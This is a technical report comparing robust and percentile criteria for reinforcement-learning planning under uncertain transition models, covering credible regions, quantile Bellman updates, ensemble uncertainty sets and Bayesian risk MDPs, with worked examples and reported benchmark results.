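Fix a policy π, and let M be any set of transition models whose posterior probability is at least 1 − δ. Let m be the lowest return of π under the models in M. The policy returns at least m under every one of these models, so

Pr( R(π, P) ≥ m ) ≥ Pr( P is in M ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The policy's VaR is the highest level that it reaches with probability at least 1 − δ, so m is at most the VaR. A planner can therefore treat the worst case over any such set as a guarantee with confidence 1 − δ, although a higher guarantee may be available.

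One set always gives the highest guarantee. Let M* contain every model under which π returns at least its VaR. By the definition of VaR, M* has a posterior probability of at least 1 − δ. The lowest return over M* is at least the VaR by construction and at most the VaR by the inequality, so it equals the VaR. In symbols,

VaR( R(π, P) ) = max over M of ( min over P in M of R(π, P) ),

where M ranges over all sets with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. For policy D at δ = 0.20, M* contains models 1 to 3, which have a total weight of 0.85, and the lowest return is 5. For policy A it contains all five models. A planner could raise A's lowest return above 1 only by leaving out models 3, 4 and 5, and their total weight of 0.30 is too much.

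The percentile criterion then maximises over policies, so it amounts to worst-case planning in which the planner chooses the policy and the excluded models together, and may exclude different models for different policies. Cohen and Hutter's agent ranks the models by posterior weight and decides which to keep before it compares any policies. The models it keeps have a total weight above β, so the inequality applies with δ = 1 − β. The agent's worst case is therefore a valid guarantee, but never a higher one than the percentile planner's.

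### Splitting one model into ten

The gap between the two guarantees can depend on how the planner lists the models. The following derivation is original to this report. Suppose we replace model 1, which has weight 0.40, with ten identical copies of weight 0.04 each. Every copy ranks below model 5, so an agent with β = 0.90 adds models to its set in a different order.

| Model | Weight | Running total |
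|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Model 4 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Model 5 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Eight copies of model 1 | 0.04 each | 0.92 |

The set now includes model 5, which both planners ignored before the split. B returns −20 under this model. The lowest returns over the set are now 1 for A, −20 for B, 3 for C and 2 for D, so the worst-case planner switches from B to C. Each policy still has the same returns with the same probabilities, so its VaR is unchanged and the percentile planner still chooses B with a guarantee of 6.

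Merging exact duplicates would undo the change, but ten models whose probabilities differ only in the sixth decimal place would still bring model 5 into the set, so the planner would need a rule for when two models are close enough to merge. Cohen and Hutter also break ties arbitrarily. With twenty equally probable models and β = 0.90, the agent plans for nineteen of them, and the tie-breaking rule alone determines which one it ignores.

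A continuous posterior gives every model a probability of zero. The natural substitute is to include the models with the highest probability density, but density depends on the scale on which the planner measures the unknowns. In the earlier transition, the rewards are 0.25, 0.25 and −1. Suppose the posterior is Dirichlet with parameters (10, 10, 1), and let p be the probability of the bad outcome. The density of p is highest at zero and falls steadily, so the densest 80 per cent of the posterior runs from 0 to 0.077, and the worst return over that range is 0.153. If the planner instead expresses p in log-odds, ln( p / (1 − p) ), the densest 80 per cent covers values of p from about 0.008 to 0.140, and the worst return drops to 0.075. The VaR is 0.153 on either scale.

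Both planners must account for any danger whose total weight is above δ = 1 − β, even if it is spread over many models, because the models they exclude never have a total weight above δ. The pessimistic agent's theorem on unprecedented events relies only on this property. Its proof uses a model of weight above 1 − β in which the event leads to zero reward. Any plan that causes the event would then have a VaR of zero too, so an agent that maximised the VaR, and deferred to its mentor whenever every plan's VaR was zero, would have the same protection.

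Below that weight, the percentile planner ignores a danger whenever doing so raises its guarantee, while the pessimistic agent forms its set without considering returns. The pessimistic agent may include an improbable disaster that the percentile planner would ignore, as it does after the split, but only because of how finely the other possibilities are divided. Lowering δ is a more predictable way to get more caution.

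### Credible regions and why they are large

Planners who want a percentile guarantee usually build a single credible region, a set that contains the true model with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, and solve the robust MDP for it instead of searching over sets. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, by Behzadian and colleagues, proves that the worst-case return over any such set, rectangular or not, is a valid guarantee.

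Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, build the region separately for each state and action, which makes it rectangular and allows the planner to use value iteration. For each state-action pair, the planner

1. draws many vectors of transition probabilities from the posterior and averages them,
2. measures the distance of each draw from the average by adding up the absolute differences between their entries, and
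3. finds the smallest radius that leaves out no more than a fraction δ/(SA) of the draws,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The true probabilities for any one pair lie outside their set with probability at most δ/(SA). There are SA pairs, so the chance that at least one set misses is at most δ. This last step is a union bound, which simply adds up the separate chances of failure.

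These regions were already an improvement on sets that use no prior. The usual construction of that kind, from Hoeffding's inequality, has a radius of

√( (2/n) · ln( SA · 2^S / δ ) )

for a pair with n observations. With 50 states, 5 actions and δ = 0.05, the radius is above 2 until n reaches 22. No two probability distributions are more than 2 apart on this measure, so the first 21 observations of each pair rule out nothing at all.

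Credible regions can still be much larger than the guarantee requires. Lobo, Zick and colleagues built one for the Dirichlet example with δ = 0.2, and its radius was 0.277. The worst model in this region gives the bad outcome a probability of about 0.18, compared with an average of 0.05, so the guaranteed return is only 0.025. The VaR is 0.153, so the planner could have guaranteed about six times as much.

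Most of the loss in this example comes from uncertainty that has no effect on the return. The two good outcomes give the same return, so how the probability is divided between them doesn't matter. But this division is the least certain part of the posterior. The probability of each good outcome has a standard deviation of 0.107, compared with 0.045 for the bad one. The radius must cover the spread in the good outcomes, and the adversary can then use the whole radius to make the bad outcome more likely.

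Petrik and Russell attribute the excess to a credible region's guarantee being stronger than the planner needs. If the region contains the true model, its worst case is a valid lower bound for every policy and every value function at once. The planner needs the bound only for the policy that the robust MDP selects and its value function. That value function is a fixed vector once the data are known, so a set can support the guarantee without having a high probability of containing the true model.

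### Fitting the set to the value function

For a fixed value function v, the planner needs a lower bound on the expected next value p·v, where p is the true vector of transition probabilities. Let g be the quantile that p·v meets or exceeds with posterior probability 1 − δ/(SA). Petrik and Russell proved that the worst case over a set of probability vectors is a valid bound at this confidence exactly when the set contains a vector q with q·v ≤ g. For this v, validity therefore depends only on how far the set extends in the direction that lowers q·v.

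The value function and the best set depend on each other, so the RSVF algorithm (robustification with sensible value functions) starts from a guessed value function. It builds the smallest ball that gives a valid bound for the guess, solves the robust MDP, and checks whether the bound is also valid for the resulting value function. If not, it adds this value function to a list and builds a new ball that works for every function on the list. The procedure may never end, in which case the planner can use credible regions for the states and actions that still fail the check.

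They tested the method on a single transition to five states with known values from 1 to 5, using 200 simulated data sets of each size. A guarantee with 95 per cent confidence should be too high about 5 per cent of the time. Guarantees from credible regions and Hoeffding sets were never too high, while those from RSVF were too high at the intended rate of 5 per cent. On two complete MDPs, a swimmer in a river and a growing pest population, RSVF gave higher guarantees than credible regions, though still never too high. In a shorter early version, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018), Russel and Petrik found that on the pest problem the gap between the guarantee and the true optimum was almost half as large as with credible regions. They attribute the remaining caution to the union bound, the approximate shape of the sets and the rectangular structure, which lets the adversary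 choose the worst case separately everywhere.

Behzadian and colleagues keep the credible region but change its shape. They define its span as the largest difference in expected next value between any two members of the set. The loss relative to the best percentile guarantee is at most

(largest span over all states and actions) / (1 − γ).

This bound does not include the set's volume, so a large set may reduce the worst-case value only slightly if it is narrow in the direction that affects the value. The algorithm therefore first plans with the average model to get a rough value function. It then gives more weight to errors in the probabilities of next states whose values are far from the middle of the range, which narrows the set along those probabilities. Finally, it rescales the set to restore the required posterior probability.

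The test measured how far the guaranteed return fell below the best return under the average model, as a fraction of that best return. The confidence level was 95 per cent, and the sets in this table use the sum of absolute differences as the distance.

| Problem | Equal weights | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|
| River swimming | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 |
| Pest population | 5.24 | 1.84 |
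| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.77 | 0.12 |

A shortfall above 1 means that the guaranteed return has the opposite sign from the return under the average model, or is a much larger loss. Reshaping reduced the shortfall by a factor of 2.8 on average (the geometric mean), though it hardly helped with inventory. For sets that use no prior, the average reduction was a factor of 1.6. Even a perfect method would leave some shortfall, because the best return under the average model is usually more than any method can guarantee.

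Behzadian and colleagues also applied their method to the Dirichlet example, and report guarantees of −0.06 with equal weights and 0.16 with optimised weights. The second figure must be slightly too high, since no set with a posterior probability of 80 per cent can guarantee more than 0.153. They sized the set by counting posterior samples, which would overstate the guarantee if the samples included too few bad cases.

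### A quantile in every state

Lobo, Zick and colleagues dispense with the explicit set and put the quantile directly into the Bellman equation. Given a value function v, their update for state s is

(Tv)(s) = maxₐ VaR( Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ) ),

where P is a draw from the posterior and the VaR uses a failure probability of δ/S. For each action, the planner considers the whole posterior distribution of the one-step value, takes its low quantile, and then picks the action for which this quantile is highest.

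Raising every entry of v by a constant c raises every quantile by γc, and raising any entry never lowers a quantile. Each update therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in ordinary value iteration, so repeated updates converge to a single value function v̂.

With posterior probability at least 1 − δ, v̂ is a lower bound on the true values of the deterministic policy that the method selects. In any one state s, the policy's true one-step value, calculated with v̂, falls below v̂(s) with posterior probability at most δ/S. By the union bound, the probability that this happens in at least one of the S states is at most δ. If it happens in none, updating v̂ once under the true model doesn't lower any of its entries. Further updates don't lower them either, and they converge to the policy's true values, which must therefore be at least v̂ in every state. The level is δ/S rather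 than δ/(SA) because the policy uses only one action in each state. This guarantee covers the value of every state, which is more than the percentile criterion requires, so v̂ gives only a lower bound on the best percentile return.

In practice the planner draws a fixed collection of models from the posterior. For each state and action, it computes the one-step value under every model and finds the required quantile, which takes time proportional to the number of models. One sweep takes about as long as running a sweep of ordinary value iteration on every model in turn. If the transition probabilities are approximately Gaussian, the planner can skip the sampling and subtract a multiple of the one-step value's standard deviation from its mean.

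The number of draws matters most when there are many states. With δ = 0.05 and 50 states, each quantile is at level 0.001, so only about one draw in a thousand falls below it. The number of draws needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the square of the probability density at the quantile, and this density is usually low so far into the tail.

Lobo, Zick and colleagues bound how far the computed guarantee can fall short of the best percentile return. Their bound uses two quantiles of the one-step value at v̂ for each state and action, at levels δ/S and 1 − (1 − δ)/S. The shortfall is at most the largest difference between these quantiles across states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. With a single state, the two levels coincide and the bound is zero. With 50 states and δ = 0.05, the levels are 0.001 and 0.981, so the difference spans nearly the whole distribution.

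More data narrow the distribution. When the posterior is approximately Gaussian, the bound becomes

2 z σ / ( (1 − γ) √N ),

where N is the amount of data, z is the normal quantile at 1 − δ/S, and σ is the largest standard deviation of a one-step value, scaled to a single observation. Four times as much data halves the bound. The number of states has a much weaker effect, since going from 50 to 5,000 raises z only from 3.09 to 4.26. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is often more important, because it multiplies the bound by 10 at γ = 0.9 and by 100 at γ = 0.99.

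### How much smaller the implied sets are

The quantile update is equivalent to a robust MDP whose uncertainty set, for each state and action, contains every probability vector with a one-step value of at least the quantile. A flat boundary separates this set from the other distributions. In the Dirichlet example at δ = 0.2, which has one uncertain transition and needs no union bound, the set contains every distribution that gives the bad outcome a probability of at most 0.077. The set is the one-step counterpart of M* and, like M*, depends on the planner's objective.

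The quantile method's guarantee is never lower than the one from credible regions built with the usual union bound. For each state and action, such a region has posterior probability at least 1 − δ/(SA). By the inequality at the start of this comparison, its worst one-step value is at most the quantile at level δ/(SA), which is at most the quantile at level δ/S. This holds for every value function, so the quantile method's final values are at least as high in every state.

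Lobo, Zick and colleagues measure the difference for large data sets, where the posterior is approximately Gaussian. They look for a single set that would give the right quantile for every possible value function, and find that it is an ellipsoid with radius Φ⁻¹(1 − δ), in units of the posterior standard deviation. A credible region with the same δ must in at least one direction be larger by a factor of at least

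√( χ²(S − 1, 1 − δ) ) / Φ⁻¹(1 − δ),

where χ²(S − 1, 1 − δ) is the 1 − δ quantile of the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of the sum of S − 1 squared independent standard normal variables. At 95 per cent confidence the factor is about 2.5 for 10 states and 5 for 50 states, and it grows roughly with the square root of the number of states.

The credible region has to contain a random point in S − 1 dimensions, which is usually far from the centre because small deviations in many directions add up. The quantile depends on the deviation in only one direction. With 10 states, the smaller ellipsoid has a radius of 1.645 and contains the true probabilities only about 2.5 per cent of the time. It still gives a valid 95 per cent bound for each fixed value function, which confirms Petrik and Russell's point that a set need not contain the true probabilities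 to support a guarantee.

These factors apply when both sets use the same confidence level for each state and action. In a complete MDP, the union bound reduces the tail probability to δ/S for the quantile method and δ/(SA) for the credible region. This makes both methods more conservative and reduces the relative difference between them. With 50 states, 5 actions and δ = 0.05, the normal quantile is 3.09 and the credible region's radius is about 9.6, so the quantile method's advantage is still large but falls from a factor of 5 to 3.1.

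### Tests of the quantile method

Lobo, Zick and colleagues compared the methods on river swimming with 5 states, an inventory problem with 30 states and 30 actions, and a pest-control problem with 50 states, in two versions that differ in the number of posterior samples. They trained each method several times, each time on a random 80 per cent of one collection of posterior models, and evaluated the policies on a second collection. The table gives the return that each method's policies reached with 95 per cent probability over the second collection, averaged over the repetitions, and higher values are better.

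| Method | River | Inventory | Pests, small | Pests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile, from samples | 68.5 | 458.0 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Quantile, Gaussian formula | 67.3 | 452.8 | −4,006 | −4,570 |
| Credible region, equal weights | 67.3 | 369.7 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Credible region, optimised weights | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 460.6 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Hoeffding | 51.5 | 0.0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

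The two credible regions measure distance by the sum of absolute differences. Regions based on the largest single difference did far worse on inventory (about 199) and on both pest problems.

The quantile method's clearest advantage over credible regions is on pest control, where optimising the region's weights recovers only part of the difference. On river swimming, every method except soft-robust and the Hoeffding sets is within the margin of error of the others. On inventory, the soft-robust method scored highest, at 460.6 compared with 458.0. The difference is small but larger than the reported margin of 0.7, so a method that does not optimise the percentile can still achieve the best percentile score.

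Lobo, Zick and colleagues credit this baseline to Ben-Tal, Bertsimas and Brown and describe it as maximising the mean of the expected returns, so it may not be the weighted sum of mean and CVaR discussed earlier. Its results show how well a planner can do by focusing on the mean, but they are weak evidence about the mean-CVaR criterion.

The quantile method loses some of its advantage as the planner accepts more risk. At δ = 0.15 it remained ahead on both pest problems and was about equal to the soft-robust method on inventory, but at δ = 0.30 the soft-robust method did better on river swimming and on the larger pest problem. The paper suggests that maximising the mean works well when the planner needs less protection. A Gaussian calculation supports this, because at δ = 0.30 the quantile of the return is only 0.52 standard deviations below its mean. The policy with the highest mean is therefore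 likely to have a high quantile too. For its guarantee to hold with 50 states, the quantile method would need to use the 0.006 quantile in each state, which is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean of the one-step value. It would then plan for much worse transitions than the criterion requires.

The second collection of models came from the same posterior as the first, so the test measures how well each method optimises the percentile under a given posterior, not how the policies would fare if the prior were wrong. The quantile method also ignores correlations between states. If one unknown, such as the pests' growth rate, affects the transitions in every state, data about one state are informative about the others, but the method still allows for a bad outcome in each state separately. Lobo, Zick and colleagues call this the method's main limitation and see no tractable way to include the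 correlations in a quantile update. They suggest trying CVaR instead because it is easier to optimise.

### The shape of the set in neural-network agents

The same question of shape arises for agents that train neural networks on a fixed dataset. Such an agent usually has no explicit posterior over transition models. It estimates Q-values, which are the expected returns from taking each action in a given state and following the agent's policy afterwards. A common method, SAC-N, trains N networks on the same data and uses the lowest estimate for each action. The networks tend to disagree about actions that are rare in the data, so the method discourages the agent from taking those actions.

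Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that SAC-N takes a worst case over a box. For each action, the box contains every value between the networks' lowest and highest estimates, so the adversary can choose the lowest value for every action at once. Suppose one network estimates 10 and 2 for two actions, and another estimates 2 and 10. A policy that picks each action half the time is worth 6 under either network's estimates, but its worst case over the box is 2 because the box contains the point (2, 2). This is the same kind of excess caution that rectangular sets cause.

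They consider two alternatives. The convex hull contains all weighted averages of the networks' estimates, and its worst case is the network that gives the policy as a whole the lowest value. In the example that value is 6. An ellipsoid uses the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the estimates and has a radius Υ large enough to contain a chosen share of them. Its worst case for a policy with action probabilities π is

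μ·π − Υ √( πᵀΣπ ),

which has the same form as the percentile objective for Gaussian rewards. For a Gaussian distribution of estimates, the ellipsoid that contains 90 per cent of them has a radius of 2.15 with two actions and 2.79 with four. The 90 per cent quantile of a fixed policy's value would need a radius of only 1.28. The ellipsoid is thus more cautious than its coverage suggests, for the same reason as a credible region over transition probabilities.

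Chenreddy and Delage collected data with policies that had different attitudes to risk, so some actions were rare in each data set. They scaled the scores so that a random policy scores 0 and a reference policy scores 100. In the first two problems, the reference policy was the optimal policy. The table gives the average scores with the smallest data sets.

| Problem | Box (SAC-N) | Convex hull | Ellipsoid, 90% |
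|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 84 | 86 | 90 |
| River swimming | 47 | 58 | 60 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 76 | 74 | 79 |
| Lunar lander | 69 | 74 | 97 |

The shape of the set mattered mainly when data were scarce. With the smallest dataset, the ellipsoid did best in all four problems, by a wide margin in the simulated lunar landing. At the intermediate size, the box did slightly better than the ellipsoid on machine replacement, 97 to 95. With the largest dataset, a hundred times the size of the smallest, the methods were nearly equal except on lunar landing, where the box scored 98 and the ellipsoid 104.

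In the first two problems, an ellipsoid containing 90 per cent of the estimates did at least as well as one containing all of them, for every amount of data. With the smallest river data set, the smaller ellipsoid scored 60 and the larger one 55. Chenreddy and Delage think the smaller ellipsoid helps by excluding outlying networks. The percentile planner similarly gives up a small share of the posterior, but the ellipsoid excludes estimates that are far from the mean in any direction, including unusually optimistic ones.

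They also replaced the separate networks with an Epinet, a single network that takes a random input and produces a different set of estimates for each draw. With a suitable design, the mean and covariance of the estimates can be computed directly from the network without sampling. This version matched the ensemble with much less computation. It was among the top three methods on each of five Atari games and the best on two.

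The share of estimates in the ellipsoid is not a confidence level for the return. The spread of the estimates depends on how the designer initialises and trains the networks, and without regularisation the training objective allows all the estimates to collapse to a single value. The scores are average returns, so they show that a better-shaped set improves typical performance, but they do not establish what return the agent would achieve at least with 90 per cent probability.

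## Which criteria can be solved state by state

The quantile method of Lobo, Zick and colleagues works one state at a time, but it gives only a lower bound on the best percentile return. In an ordinary MDP, working state by state gives the exact optimum, because the value of a state captures everything about the future that matters for the current choice. If a criterion for uncertain models has its own Bellman equation, the planner can use value iteration and a stationary policy is enough. Otherwise, the best policy may have to depend on the whole history.

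The earlier example with a good and a bad state shows both cases. Suppose that p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and then stays fixed. A planner who maximises the posterior mean return benefits from memory, since learning from the first round gives an average return of 3.01, while every stationary policy averages 2.37. A worst-case planner gains nothing from memory, because every policy returns 2.37 when p is ½, and picking an action at random on each visit returns 2.37 whatever p is.

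### One framework for all the criteria

Benyamine and colleagues worked out which criteria have a Bellman equation. They define each criterion by a risk measure ρ, a rule that turns a random return into a single number. They treat the transition model P as random and give each policy π the score ρ( R(π, P) ).

| Criterion | Risk measure ρ |
|---|---|
| Robust MDP | Lowest possible return |
| Optimistic MDP | Highest possible return |
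| Multi-model MDP | Mean |
| Percentile | VaR |
| Soft-robust | Weighted sum of mean and CVaR |

The value of state s under policy π is ρ applied to the return from s onwards. The natural Bellman update applies ρ to a single step instead:

(T_π v)(s) = ρ( Σₐ π(s, a) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ) )

Benyamine and colleagues then state two conditions for dynamic programming, the general name for methods like value iteration. The update must leave the values of every stationary policy unchanged, and the corresponding update with a maximum over policies must leave the optimal values unchanged.

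Each condition must hold in every MDP where the uncertain probabilities are independent between states and their possible values form a convex set (one with no gaps). These restrictions make the conditions easier to meet, and without them even the worst-case criterion would fail. For instance, if p could only be 0 or 1, the policy that learns from the first round would guarantee 4.29, while no stationary policy could guarantee more than 2.37.

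Suppose that ρ meets both conditions, never falls when the return rises under every model, and increases by c when every return increases by c. Benyamine and colleagues proved that some stationary policy is then optimal from every starting state. They also proved that value iteration and policy iteration converge to the optimal values, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as γⁿ, where n is the number of rounds.

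The update converges for any ρ with the last two properties, whether or not the conditions hold. Putting CVaR into the Bellman equation therefore always produces an answer, but convergence is not evidence that this answer equals the CVaR of the return.

### Why the mean fails when the model is fixed

The process that pays 1 per step until it ends shows how the update can go wrong. Its continuation probability X is uniform between 0 and 1, γ is ½, and the true mean return with X fixed is 2 ln 2, about 1.386. One Bellman step starting from this value gives

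1 + ½ · ½ · 1.386 = 1.347,

so the true value does not satisfy the equation. Repeating the step lowers the result further, towards 1.333, which is the return of the average model.

The step multiplies the average of X by the average future value. But when X is fixed, a high X makes the process both more likely to continue and more valuable if it does. The missing 0.040 is γ times the covariance between X and the future value. If X is redrawn at every step, the covariance is zero and the equation correctly gives 1.333.

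### The criteria that pass

The main theorem covers every monotone risk measure that depends only on the probability distribution of the return. With static uncertainty, only the lowest and the highest possible return satisfy the conditions. With resampled uncertainty, the mean also satisfies them. Under both kinds of uncertainty, the theorem therefore rules out the percentile criterion and the soft-robust criterion with any λ above zero.

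The proof uses a small MDP with a single action. From the start, the system goes to a left branch with probability Z and to a right branch with probability 1 − Z. The branches have values X and Y, and all three quantities are uncertain and independent. The system passes each uncertain transition at most once, so it makes no difference whether the model is static or resampled. The Bellman equation requires

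ρ( γ(ZX + (1 − Z)Y) ) = ρ( γ(Zρ(X) + (1 − Z)ρ(Y)) ).

Benyamine and colleagues also show that when a return is known with certainty, ρ must equal that return. Setting Z = 1 then gives ρ(γX) = γρ(X), so discounting a return must discount its score by the same factor. Setting Z = ½ gives ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so the score of a sum of independent returns must equal the sum of their scores.

CVaR and VaR both fail the additivity requirement. Suppose X and Y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.10. Each has a CVaR of 0.05 and a VaR of 0.10, but their sum has a CVaR of 0.30 and a VaR of 0.45 because both are rarely low at once. The VaR of a sum can also be lower than the sum of the VaRs, as with the firm whose three separate promises of 6 supported a total promise of only −8. VaR does satisfy the Bellman equation in the two-state example, where the return rises steadily with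 the single unknown X. It fails only when several independent unknowns combine.

The entropic risk measure, −(1/a) ln E( exp(−aZ) ) for a return Z and a degree of caution a, is additive for independent returns but fails the discounting requirement. For a Gaussian return it equals the mean minus a/2 times the variance. Discounting by 0.9 multiplies the mean by 0.9 but the variance by 0.81, so a planner becomes less cautious about a risk just because it is further in the future.

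A theorem by Mu and co-workers shows that every monotone and additive measure is a mixture of entropic measures. The discounting requirement eliminates all of these except weighted averages of the lowest return, the mean and the highest return. Setting Y = 0 in the equation rules out averages that combine two or more of the three, because it requires ρ(ZX) = ρ(Z)ρ(X) for non-negative X. For example, an equal mixture of the lowest return and the mean gives 0.25 for each of two independent uniform variables on [0, 1]. The equation therefore requires 0.0625 for their product, but the mixture gives 0.125. The soft-robust criterion with λ = ½ approaches this mixture as δ shrinks to zero, so making the tail extremely small does not make the criterion satisfy the equation.

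A second theorem replaces monotonicity with a continuity assumption, under which small changes in the distribution of returns cause only small changes in ρ. Under this assumption, the mean is the only criterion that can be solved state by state when uncertainty is resampled, and no criterion can be when uncertainty is static. Additivity and discounting imply that the average of many independent copies of a return has the same score as one copy. Since that average converges to the mean, continuity makes the score equal to the mean.

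These results concern which criteria can be solved state by state in every problem of the class. A state-by-state calculation with VaR still gives the right answer in a problem with one uncertain transition that the system encounters once. The theorems also don't rule out other methods of computing the best policy.

### Adding variables or optimising directly

A Bellman equation may reappear when the planner includes more information in the state. In the two-state example, the missing information is how long the process has lasted, since each continuation is evidence that X is high. After n continuations the posterior mean of X is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the values satisfy

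vₙ = 1 + ½ · (n + 1)/(n + 2) · vₙ₊₁.

Solving from the start gives v₀ = 1 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/32 + …, which is exactly 2 ln 2.

A Bayes-adaptive MDP does the same in general by including the posterior in the state. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) recommends this model as more balanced than planning for extreme scenarios, and extends it with risk measures for both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The drawback is the size of the resulting state space. With 50 states and 5 actions, a Dirichlet posterior has 12,500 transition counts, and the planner would need a value for every combination of counts that could occur.

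Some risk measures can also be optimised state by state within a single known model if the planner tracks an extra variable. According to Benyamine and colleagues, this variable is the rewards collected so far for CVaR, the risk level for VaR, and the time step for the discounted entropic measure. Tracking the risk level is enough to evaluate a fixed policy by CVaR, but not to find the best one. Benyamine and colleagues suggest that similar additions might work for epistemic uncertainty.

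Another option is to avoid the Bellman equation, as Wang and colleagues do with their gradient method. This leaves the meaning of the criterion unchanged, but a gradient method that searches only stationary policies can miss the best policy. In the example with p uniform between 0 and 1, every stationary policy has the same mean return, so the gradient is zero everywhere, although a policy with memory would gain 0.64.

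### Applying the risk measure at every step

The remaining approach changes the criterion so that it has a Bellman equation. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Ren and Zhou, 2021) proposes a nested criterion for problems with a finite number of steps. It applies the risk measure at the last step, using the posterior at that step, then applies it again to the result at the step before, and so on back to the first step. This formulation accounts for the data that will arrive at later steps, and the paper gives an approximate algorithm for the CVaR version.

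For problems without a fixed end, later work by Wang and Zhou keeps the current posterior throughout the plan and recalculates when new data arrive. The values satisfy

v(s) = maxₐ ( r(s, a) + γ ρ( Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) v(s′) ) ),

where P comes from the current posterior. Song, Wang and Zhou study the case where ρ is a quantile in *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*. Their update has the same form as the one in Lobo, Zick and colleagues' method. Here q denotes the quantile level used at each step, to distinguish it from δ, the failure probability for the whole return.

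A nested quantile at q = 0.10 can differ from the return that the policy reaches with 90 per cent probability. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to any of 100 states, whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 under the posterior. The nested calculation assigns 0.10 to each state and therefore 0.10 to the action, before discounting. But the average over the 100 states is almost certainly close to ½, and it exceeds 0.46 with 90 per cent probability. If a single uncertain transition produced the same distribution of returns, the nested value would be 0.46. The nested criterion therefore depends on how the uncertainty is spread over the steps, which is why the theorem does not apply to it.

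The nested value can also be too high. Suppose there are only three next states, each worth 6 or −20 with the same probabilities as the firm's three sites. The nested value at q = 0.10 is 6, but the firm's total at the same q is −8, an average of only −2.67.

Song and colleagues show that a stricter level gives a valid guarantee. If the posteriors for the S states are independent, the planner should use

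q = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/S).

For any fixed policy, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, the true value is then at least the nested value in every state. With three uncertain states and δ = 0.10, q is 0.035 and the nested value falls from 6 to −20, a valid but very cautious bound. Using independence gains little over dividing δ by S. For 50 states and δ = 0.05, it raises q only from 0.00100 to 0.00103.

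A planner who instead uses q = 0.10 in each of 50 states has a formal guarantee of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. The true probability may be far higher, as the example with 100 next states suggests, but the planner would have to estimate it by sampling models from the posterior.

### Caution and exploration

Everything so far concerns a planner with a fixed data set. One who keeps interacting with the system must also consider what each action will reveal. Song and colleagues show that q then controls exploration as well as caution. After n observations of a state and action, the quantile changes the estimated next-step value on average by approximately

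z · √( Var(v(s′)) / n ),

where z is the standard normal quantile at level q. If the values of the next states have a standard deviation of 2, then after 25 observations q = 0.10 subtracts 0.51 and q = 0.90 adds 0.51. At q = 0.50 there is no adjustment. A low level therefore discourages actions that the planner has rarely tried, and a high level encourages them. Four times as much data halves the effect.

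Early caution can prevent large losses. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a safe action gives a fixed reward, and a risky one leads irreversibly to a good or a bad state. Suppose the safe reward is 0.5 per step, the good and bad states give 1 and −1 per step, and γ is 0.9. If the posterior probability of the good state is 0.8, the mean return is 5.4 for the risky action and 5 for the safe one. A planner who maximises the mean takes the risk and, with probability 0.2, gets a return 14 lower than the safe action's. A planner with q = 0.05 chooses the safe action and gives up at most 4.

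In another of their examples, permanent caution prevents learning. A safe action again gives a reward of 0.5 per step. A test gives no reward but reveals whether a further action will lead to a reward of 1 at every later step. There is a 0.9 probability that it will, in which case testing and then taking that action returns 8.1. At q = 0.05, the nested calculation ignores what the test would reveal, so it values the further action at zero even after the test. It values testing at 4.5 and the safe action at 5, so the planner takes the safe action at every step and never learns whether the further action would lead to the reward.

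Song and colleagues call this a "self-confirming trap". Cohen and Hutter's agent can fall into a similar trap when it has no mentor. A planner that anticipated the information would still not escape, because testing returns only 4.5 if the result is bad. To justify testing, the planner has to accept some risk or consider the average return.

Their solution is to change q as data arrive. The algorithm divides time into rounds of random length, with an average of 1/(1 − γ) steps. At the start of round k it updates the posterior and sets

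q(s, a) = max( 1 − κ · m(s, a) · ln(2k)/√k , q_min ),

where m(s, a) is the number of visits to the state-action pair relative to the average, κ controls the strength of the caution, and q_min is the lowest permitted level. With κ = 1 and q_min = 0.20, the levels would be as follows.

| Round | Visited 3 times the average | Average visits | Visited a tenth of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
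| 100 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

At first, the schedule is cautious only about actions the planner has tried reasonably often. An action with few visits gets an optimistic value as soon as the counts become uneven, even though the planner knows least about it. If a single mistake could be ruinous, the schedule would need further limits to be safe.

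Song and colleagues measure performance by Bayesian regret, the total shortfall relative to the optimal policy for the true model, averaged over the prior. After T steps, their upper bound on the regret grows in proportion to

( γ√(SAT) + κSA√T ) / (1 − γ)²,

apart from logarithmic factors, the effect of q_min and a term that does not grow with T. The κ term is the price of early caution. With 50 states, 5 actions and κ = 1, it is about 16 times as large as the other term without its factor γ. Setting κ = 1/√(SA) makes the two comparable, but then q never falls below 0.93 for a pair with an average number of visits, so the planner is hardly cautious at all.

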